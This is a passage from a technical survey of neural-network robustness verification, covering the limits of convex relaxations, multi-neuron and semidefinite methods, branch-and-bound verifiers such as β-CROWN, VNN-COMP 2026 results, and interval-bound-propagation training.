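If P_opt were usually close to P, better solvers would be enough to make certificates tight. Salman and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks by solving the relaxation exactly, including the linear programs that bound each hidden neuron. They solved about 100 million programs, using 22 years of processor time. They estimated that a single processor would need about 11 days for ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons.

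They compared the results with those from PGD, Wong and Kolter's algorithm, which picks its dual point greedily, and Tjeng and colleagues' exact mixed-integer verifier, which had a one-hour time limit. The table shows some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Where the exact verifier ran out of time on some images, the table gives the range in which the true error must lie.

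| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Exact verifier | Optimal relaxation | Greedy dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on PGD examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| on PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the convex bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
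| on the convex bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.1, the exact verifier proved that the error under attack is at most 34.37%, while the optimal relaxation could prove only a bound of 61.59%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but no layer-wise relaxation can prove it. Solving the relaxation exactly instead of using the greedy dual lowered the error bound by just under ten percentage points.

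The relaxation was much tighter on the networks trained with the convex bound. It came within 2.8 percentage points of the exact error at ε = 0.1 and within 0.32 points at ε = 0.3. But the ε = 0.3 network has little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of the unaltered images.

The earlier finding that PGD radii are 1.5 to 5 times as large as certified radii comes from MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found a ratio of 1.5 to 2. The table shows mean ℓ∞ radii for a small convolutional network on each dataset.

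| Dataset | Training | Greedy dual | Optimal relaxation | PGD | PGD ÷ optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | on PGD examples | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | on the convex bound | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | on PGD examples | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.4 |
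| CIFAR-10 | on the convex bound | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

These figures are rough because each mean covers only ten images and the search for the optimal radius stopped once it was accurate to within 5% of the greedy radius. Some of the gap may come from failed attacks. On the two-layer networks, however, the exact verifier showed that the PGD bound was often close to the true value, unlike the bound from the relaxation.

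An intermediate method kept the greedy pre-activation bounds and solved only the final program exactly. On the ordinary MNIST network in the table, this raised the mean radius from 0.0150 to 0.0163. Solving for the pre-activation bounds as well raised it to 0.0189, so most of the improvement came from tighter bounds on the hidden layers.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues name three causes. One is that the relaxation bounds each neuron separately and ignores which combinations of values can occur within a layer. In the two-neuron example, the reachable pairs of pre-activations form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The triangles allow the whole square from −2 to 2, which has twice the area. Relaxing the two ReLUs together over the diamond would give the exact maximum of 2.

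This loss can be larger for ℓ2 balls. If the inputs to n ReLUs fill an ℓ2 ball centred at zero, bounding each input separately gives the box around that ball, and the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that the offset in the resulting linear bound can be up to √n times larger than necessary, or 10 times for 100 neurons.

Another cause is that errors accumulate from layer to layer, which fits the MNIST results. Among networks with 100 neurons per layer trained on PGD examples, the PGD radius was 1.9 times the optimal certified radius with two hidden layers and 3.7 times with nine.

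The remaining cause is specific to ReLUs, where every unstable neuron adds some error. Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, although the number of cases can grow exponentially. According to *(DNN)^2* (2026), branch-and-bound is still the usual remedy for loose linear programs.

The limit does not apply to methods outside the framework, such as exact verifiers, some semidefinite relaxations, and bounds on a local Lipschitz constant like RecurJac's. None of these methods is always better. For instance, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when each layer has one neuron.

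The limit also depends on treating each ReLU as a function of a single number, its pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) exceeded the limit by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, still one neuron at a time.

### Changing the network instead of the bound

The limit depends on the particular network, and training can change the weights until even a loose method gives a tight bound. Salman and colleagues therefore accept that certified training can succeed despite the limit. Their MNIST results support this, but their CIFAR-10 results are less clear because the four networks trained on the convex bound still had PGD radii 1.8 to 2.2 times the optimal certified radii.

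Even interval bounds can be tight in principle. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs in the region. The result also holds for tighter convex relaxations.

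Two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds the first expression between −1 and 2 because it bounds the two ReLUs separately. It bounds the second between 0 and 1, which is exact. The outer ReLU cuts off the negative values that the inner interval allows.

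The general proof uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping each slice's output limits its interval error to the slice's height. For any box, at most four slices contribute an error, two to the lower bound and two to the upper.

The proof's construction is exponential in the size of the domain, so it does not give a practical training method. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. They also proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient construction exists. Finding a provably robust network can therefore be hard even when a robust one is available.

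A small error δ also matters. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied points on a line with alternating labels, spaced 2 apart. Balls of any radius below 1 around these points do not overlap, so a network can in principle classify every point in them correctly. But even with three balls, no ReLU network has interval bounds that prove that it does so for every radius below 1.

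The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. None of them can have an interval proof of robustness at a single radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. That is nine points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Some one-hidden-layer networks do classify the points robustly, but interval analysis cannot prove it.

Mirman and colleagues suggest that these limits explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was then about 60% at best, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this, because it rules out only a single network that works for all radii below 1. For any one of those radii, the 2019 theorem guarantees that a deep enough network with an interval proof exists. Low certified accuracy at a fixed radius may therefore be due more to network size or the difficulty of training.

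### Functions with exact bounds

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* studies continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, like those that ReLU networks compute. It examines which of these functions a ReLU network can compute with bounds that equal the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

With a single input, some network has exact interval bounds for any such function that is monotone, meaning that it never changes direction. Intervals fail for some convex functions, including the absolute value. On the range from −1 to 1, they bound ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by 2, although its maximum is 1. The triangles give

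(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which is exact. This works for every convex function of one input because the top side of each triangle is a chord between the ends of the range, and the chords of several convex functions add up to the chord of their sum.

Linear bounds with one lower line per ReLU can also be exact for convex functions of one input, but for far fewer networks than the triangle relaxation. A convex function with ten bends can be written as a linear function plus ten ReLUs, each facing left or right, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all 1,024 combinations. With the lower slope fixed at 0, the bounds are exact only if every ReLU faces away from the function's minimum. A tighter relaxation may therefore increase the number of suitable networks that training can find.

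With two inputs, even the triangles fail on very simple functions. The larger of x and y equals

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the top side of the triangle gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this upper bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. The failure is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range.

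Adding neurons or layers cannot remove the error. A finite ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many linear regions, so some small square centred on the line x = y contains no ReLU switches except exactly on that line. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that on this square, the triangle bounds of any network computing max(x, y) are no tighter than those of the one-ReLU formula above. The formula's upper bound is too high on every square centred on the line, so no network computing max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on all boxes.

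This does not contradict the 2019 approximation theorem. On a square with sides of length s, the formula's error is s/2, which can be very small but not zero. A certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* shows that relaxations that handle several neurons together can bound max(x, y) exactly using the same one-ReLU formula.

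## 2018 to 2026: tighter relaxations and branch-and-bound

In the two-neuron example, the triangle relaxation bounds the output by 3, although the true maximum is 2. No choice of slopes can close the gap, because the 2019 limit applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. The strongest verifiers now combine two ways past this limit. They use a smaller convex set that accounts for how neurons depend on each other or on their shared inputs, and they split the problem into cases and relax each case separately.

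### Using each neuron's inputs

In the example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the neurons compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is z₁ + z₂. The triangle's upper line for the first neuron is

z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The line depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, −1), the sum and the neuron's true output are both 0, but the line allows an output of 1.

In 2020, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relaxed the ReLU over all the inputs that feed it. For the first neuron, the smallest convex set over the square of inputs has two upper faces instead of one:

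z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The triangle's line is the average of these two, so together they are never looser. At (1, −1) they give the exact output, 0. The corresponding inequalities for the second neuron are z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ to z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2,

which is exact, even though no constraint mentions both neurons.

The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the most violated one in linear time, so a solver can add inequalities only as needed. They also gave a faster version that works by propagation. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, and the method ignores any dependence among them by allowing every combination of values within their individual bounds.

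### Relaxing several neurons together

The k-ReLU method, which Singh and colleagues proposed in 2019, relaxes k neurons of a layer jointly. For a pair of neurons, it bounds the sum and the difference of the pre-activations as well as each one separately. In the example,

ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ = 2x₁ and ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ = 2x₂,

and both lie between −2 and 2. Together these limits say that |ẑ₁| + |ẑ₂| ≤ 2, which describes the diamond of reachable pre-activations exactly.

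The method then cuts the diamond into four pieces according to which neurons are on. Both ReLUs are linear on each piece, so each piece gives a convex set of pre-activations and outputs. The joint relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains all four. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ |ẑ₁| + |ẑ₂| ≤ 2 on every piece. The linear inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 therefore also holds on the joint relaxation, which lowers the bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

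A group of k neurons needs 3ᵏ − 1 bounds on its pre-activations and has up to 2ᵏ pieces. Three neurons need 26 bounds and have up to 8 pieces, while five need 242 bounds and have up to 32 pieces, so in practice the groups are small. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, approximates the combined set, which makes it fast enough to use many overlapping groups. It also handles sigmoid and tanh. PRIMA verified up to 20% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

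### The limit of joint relaxations

Larger groups do not remove the problem entirely. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, whose first layer computes z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x). At most one of them is positive. The second layer computes the smaller of the two,

z₁ − ReLU(z₁ − z₂),

which is always 0. The reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The smallest convex set containing them is a filled triangle, which includes the point (½, ½). There the second layer would output ½. A relaxation that handles each layer perfectly, with all its neurons together, therefore still gives an upper bound of ½ instead of 0.

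Relaxing both layers together solves the problem for this network, but not for all networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even a relaxation that captures any fixed, finite number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible is incomplete.

They also prove that joint relaxations can become complete if we add a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs to the network or divide the input region into convex pieces. Adding ReLUs does not work for single-neuron relaxations. Dividing the region can help them too, but they may need more pieces. In the example, cutting the input range at x = 0 leaves only one of the two segments in each half, so the bound is exactly 0.

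### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to capture dependence between neurons starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The last equation forces z to equal either 0 or ẑ. The only nonlinear terms are products of two variables, and a semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable.

In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a convex relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, following their earlier certificate for networks with one hidden layer. Let v = (1, x, z), where x contains the inputs and z contains all the neuron outputs. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, so each constraint on the network becomes linear in P. P also has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition and drops the rank condition, which makes the problem convex.

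In the two-neuron example, the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Dropping the rank condition lets each variable act as a vector instead of a number. The worst case occurs when x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, which do not correspond to any pair of real inputs. The bound is still tighter than the triangle relaxation's bound of 3 because P includes entries that link the two neurons.

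The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation has a row and a column for every input and neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that semidefinite methods remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with better solvers and hardware acceleration. These methods also take too long to bound every hidden neuron, so they usually have to rely on looser pre-activation bounds from other methods.

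### Keeping only some of the products

In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) start from the triangle relaxation and add variables for a few products. In the main experiments, they add at most 32 variables per hidden layer. For products of neurons in the same layer, they favour neurons with a wide pre-activation range and a large effect on the margin.

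Two kinds of constraint tie each new variable to the factors of the product it represents. The first kind comes from multiplying quantities that cannot be negative. For example, if x is at least l and z is at least 0, then (x − l)z ≥ 0, so the variable for xz must be at least lz. Using the upper limits as well gives four linear inequalities in total. The second kind requires the square of the variable for xz to be at most the variable for x² times the variable for z². This is the eigenvalue condition applied to a 2 × 2 part of P instead of the whole matrix, and solvers can treat it as a second-order cone constraint.

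Maleki and colleagues compared the relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| triangle linear program | 12.31% | not reported |
| second-order cones | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| cascade of all three | 86.15% | 45.06 |

Accuracy under PGD was 90%, so the semidefinite relaxation came within four percentage points of the best possible result, but it took about five and a half hours per image. The cascade handles each rival class separately and moves to a slower method only if the faster ones fail. The fastest cascade also uses a quicker procedure for its semidefinite stage. The network suits the semidefinite method unusually well because it was trained with a penalty based on semidefinite bounds.

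### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The semidefinite relaxation can also be made tighter. Each pre-activation ẑ equals z − n, where z is the neuron's output, n is the part that the ReLU removes, and both are nonnegative. Products of these variables must therefore be nonnegative too, but the semidefinite relaxation does not enforce this. Adding the requirement gives the doubly non-negative relaxation. In experiments by Brown and colleagues in 2022, omitting the requirement produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

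In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this relaxation without storing the full matrix. They replaced the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has two columns, so the number of unknowns grows linearly with the network's size. A standard solver for the full matrix ran out of memory on a test network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons.

The replacement makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver can stop at a point that is only locally optimal, which may overstate the smallest margin and gives no valid certificate by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore run a second calculation to try to prove global optimality. On random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the method found the exact answer in 95% of cases, and the second calculation confirmed each of those answers. But that calculation is a semidefinite program of the same dimension as the original, so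 the complete method does not yet scale. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound starts with one relaxation of the whole problem. If the bound is good enough, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. It then splits any case whose bound is still too weak.

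Suppose the aim is to prove that the output of the two-neuron network stays below 2.5. The triangles give 3, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, z₁ is 0 and the output is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2. If it is on, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and the output is at most

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

which still reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). One split therefore leaves the overall bound at 3. The verifier splits the second case again, this time on the second neuron. With both neurons on, the output is 2x₁, and with only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, so the proof is complete and the bound is exact.

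A verifier that splits on unstable neurons can always decide whether a ReLU network is robust, given enough time, because the network is linear once each of these neurons is fixed as active or inactive. The number of cases can double with each split, so success depends on bounds tight enough to settle most cases early. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input region instead of the neurons. The bounding step can use any sound bound, including the Taylor bounds that researchers have developed since 2024.

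### β-CROWN: split constraints as multipliers

Each split adds an inequality, such as ẑ₁ ≥ 0 when the first neuron is on. A linear programming solver can include this inequality directly, but solving a linear program for every case is slow. Linear bound propagation is much faster, but it ends by minimising a linear function over the norm ball, with no obvious way to include conditions on hidden neurons. Ignoring those conditions can leave the bound loose even after every neuron has a fixed state.

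The lower bound on the example's output shows the problem. With both neurons on, the output is 2x₁, whose minimum over the whole square is −2. The split constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 rule out the negative values. To use them, subtract each one with a nonnegative multiplier:

2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

In this case the subtracted terms are never negative, so the new expression never exceeds the output. Its minimum over the square is therefore a valid lower bound. This bound is −2 when both multipliers are 0, −1 when both are ½, and 0, the exact minimum, when both are 1.

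β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea to every split neuron. During the backward pass, the multiplier changes the coefficient of the neuron's pre-activation before the pass continues to earlier layers. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of α-CROWN, and any nonnegative values give a valid bound, so the tuning can stop early. The method does not need a linear programming solver, and a GPU can process many cases at once. Wang and colleagues found it up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with linear programs. The verifier built around these methods is called α,β-CROWN.

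Because smooth activations have no on and off states to split, GenBaB, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, splits the range of the pre-activation at a chosen point. Bounding lines fit more closely over the shorter ranges. For example, splitting the earlier tanh range of −1 to 2 at zero gives a convex piece and a concave piece, each bounded on one side by its chord.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes part of the relaxation. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes to bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier, as with split constraints. It takes these planes from a mixed-integer solver.

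BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from the search itself. The exact description of a ReLU in Tjeng and colleagues' verifier uses a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the search on the two-neuron network has already proved the case with both neurons on. It can then exclude that case everywhere else by requiring

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

The exact description also includes the constraint z ≤ ua, where u is the upper pre-activation bound, here 2. Combined with the cutting plane a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, this gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2, even if a₁ and a₂ are fractional. One solved case and one cutting plane therefore complete the proof. On larger networks, BICCOS also tries to remove splits that a proof did not need, so the resulting inequality excludes more cases.

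Clip-and-Verify joined α,β-CROWN in 2025, and its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The method uses linear constraints to remove parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. In the case with both neurons on, for instance, the two split constraints add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0, so half of the input square can be removed. The developers report that the method can more than halve the problem size and running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system is stable.

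### Large radii and ℓ2 balls

Branch-and-bound becomes less effective as the radius grows, because more neurons are unstable and each relaxation is looser. Maleki and colleagues saw this on two MNIST networks trained for certification at radius 0.1. At radius 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on both. The second-order cone method finished, because its relaxation has a fixed size, but it certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images, while accuracy under PGD was 32% and 34.33%.

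At the other radii, the cone method usually certified slightly more images than α,β-CROWN, which ran with a two-minute limit per property on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. They differed by at most eight of the 300 MNIST images and two of the 200 CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the cone method took about two and a half times as long.

The ℓ2 norm causes a different problem, since bounding each neuron separately replaces a ball with a much larger box. SDP-CROWN, described earlier, tightens the bound by adding an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But a weight matrix generally tilts the ball and stretches it unequally, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the result can be far too wide in some directions.

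Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape by requiring that the pre-activations equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's set. An exact treatment would limit the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix at every step. They use a simpler test, because no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds its largest row total (the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries in the row). For convolutional layers most entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the totals quickly. They also let the optimiser choose the slopes of the bounding lines freely, and they add split constraints with β multipliers.

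The table gives some of their results as percentages of images verified. The first two networks have small Lipschitz constants because of how they were trained, and the other two do not. The branch-and-bound methods had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Layer-norm product | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branching | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
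| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 77% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 33% | 3% | 49.5% | 52.5% | 58% | 59.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 0% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

On the first network, multiplying the layer norms verified 77% of the images in about a second each, while β-CROWN verified none. On the last two, multiplying the norms was useless. BICCOS gained at most 1.5 percentage points over β-CROWN on these four networks, so for ℓ2 balls a better relaxation helped much more than better cutting planes.

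### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The time limits for a standard benchmark add up to at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

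α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines zonotopes, tuned slopes and mixed-integer programming with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

The competition also shows how much faster verification has become since *Reluplex*. One benchmark has 186 instances based on that paper's ten properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186.

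SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of what branch-and-bound adds, because it runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, in that order. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The gap in proofs is partly due to the choice of instances, since several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

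The next table shows the share of instances that the top four tools solved on the larger vision benchmarks and on one benchmark built from certified training. A tool solves an instance by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
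| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| object detection, small YOLO | 72 | 91.7% | 88.9% | 69.4% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| certified training | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, while the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 and were harder to verify. Transformers multiply computed values together and use several activations that are harder to bound than the ReLU.

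The structure of a network can also make the same function harder to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, and SuperSimple solved 43.3%.

### Networks trained for certification

The certified-training benchmark uses six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, about 5%. The 60 competition instances cover a range of difficulty, and 18 of them come from those timeouts. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had about six minutes per instance and solved 38 of the 60.

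The timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timed out on another 6.58% of images. A wider version had 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true accuracy under attack therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the second, so either could be more robust.

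### Wrong answers and numerical tolerance

The true answer to most instances is unknown, so the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers, using a construction similar to that in *Reluplex*. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs, found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

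A penalty can result from either a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool, received 955 penalties in the main track, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties in total and nnenum 58, most of them on a benchmark for text classification.

A high score does not prove soundness either. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported them for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. SobolBox uses only sampled outputs to judge many properties safe, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. It still received credit for declaring 204 properties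 safe, because the competition scores the answer and does not check a proof.

Rounding creates another difficulty. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. Relaxing the constraints can turn a safe instance into an unsafe one, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and could overturn another tool's proof. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received full points, but its counterexample could not overturn a proof.

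The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so its output can differ from that of the exact network that most verifiers analyze, and it cannot settle every borderline case. Murray exploited the same mismatch to produce false Lipschitz certificates. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to test soundness more rigorously, and in the longer term they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

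## 2018 to 2026: training networks so that they can be certified

Branch-and-bound raises certified accuracy by taking more time on each image. Training can raise it too, because networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Wong and Kolter exploited this by training on their dual bound. In 2018, researchers found that training on a much cruder bound often produces better networks.

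### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the box around each layer's values as a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so it can act on the two ends of each range separately. The midpoint and half-width of the new range then enter the next layer.

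In the two-neuron example, every entry of |W| is 1, so both pre-activations have radius 2, which leads to the upper bound of 4 found earlier. The input x₂ enters the two neurons with opposite signs, but |W| discards those signs, so the contributions of x₂ add up instead of cancelling.

The same effect appears without any ReLUs. Two consecutive linear layers have an exact output radius of |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The two agree when all the paths from an input to an output have the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the boxes that IBP builds layer by layer with the smallest box around the true outputs, and finds that training with IBP brings them closer. This restricts the weights, which tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

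Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bounds at the output by merging the last layer with the subtraction of one class score from another. Suppose a neuron z lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 3z and a rival scores 2z. Bounding the two scores separately allows a margin as low as 0 − 2 = −2. After merging, the margin is simply z, which is at least 0.

### The training schedule

The training loss is a weighted sum,

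κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the IBP bounds).

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and lower it gradually to ½. They also start with ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the two losses are equal, and raise ε slowly to its final value. In an ablation, they found the schedule for ε necessary. The final value is often larger than the radius they want to certify. For example, they trained at 0.4 to certify MNIST at 0.3.

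IBP training is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training on PGD examples and two minutes for Wong and colleagues' random projections. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and try more settings.

They then checked the networks with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, with ten minutes per image, and counted unresolved images as errors.

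| Dataset | ε | Test error | Error bound from IBP | Error bound from the exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

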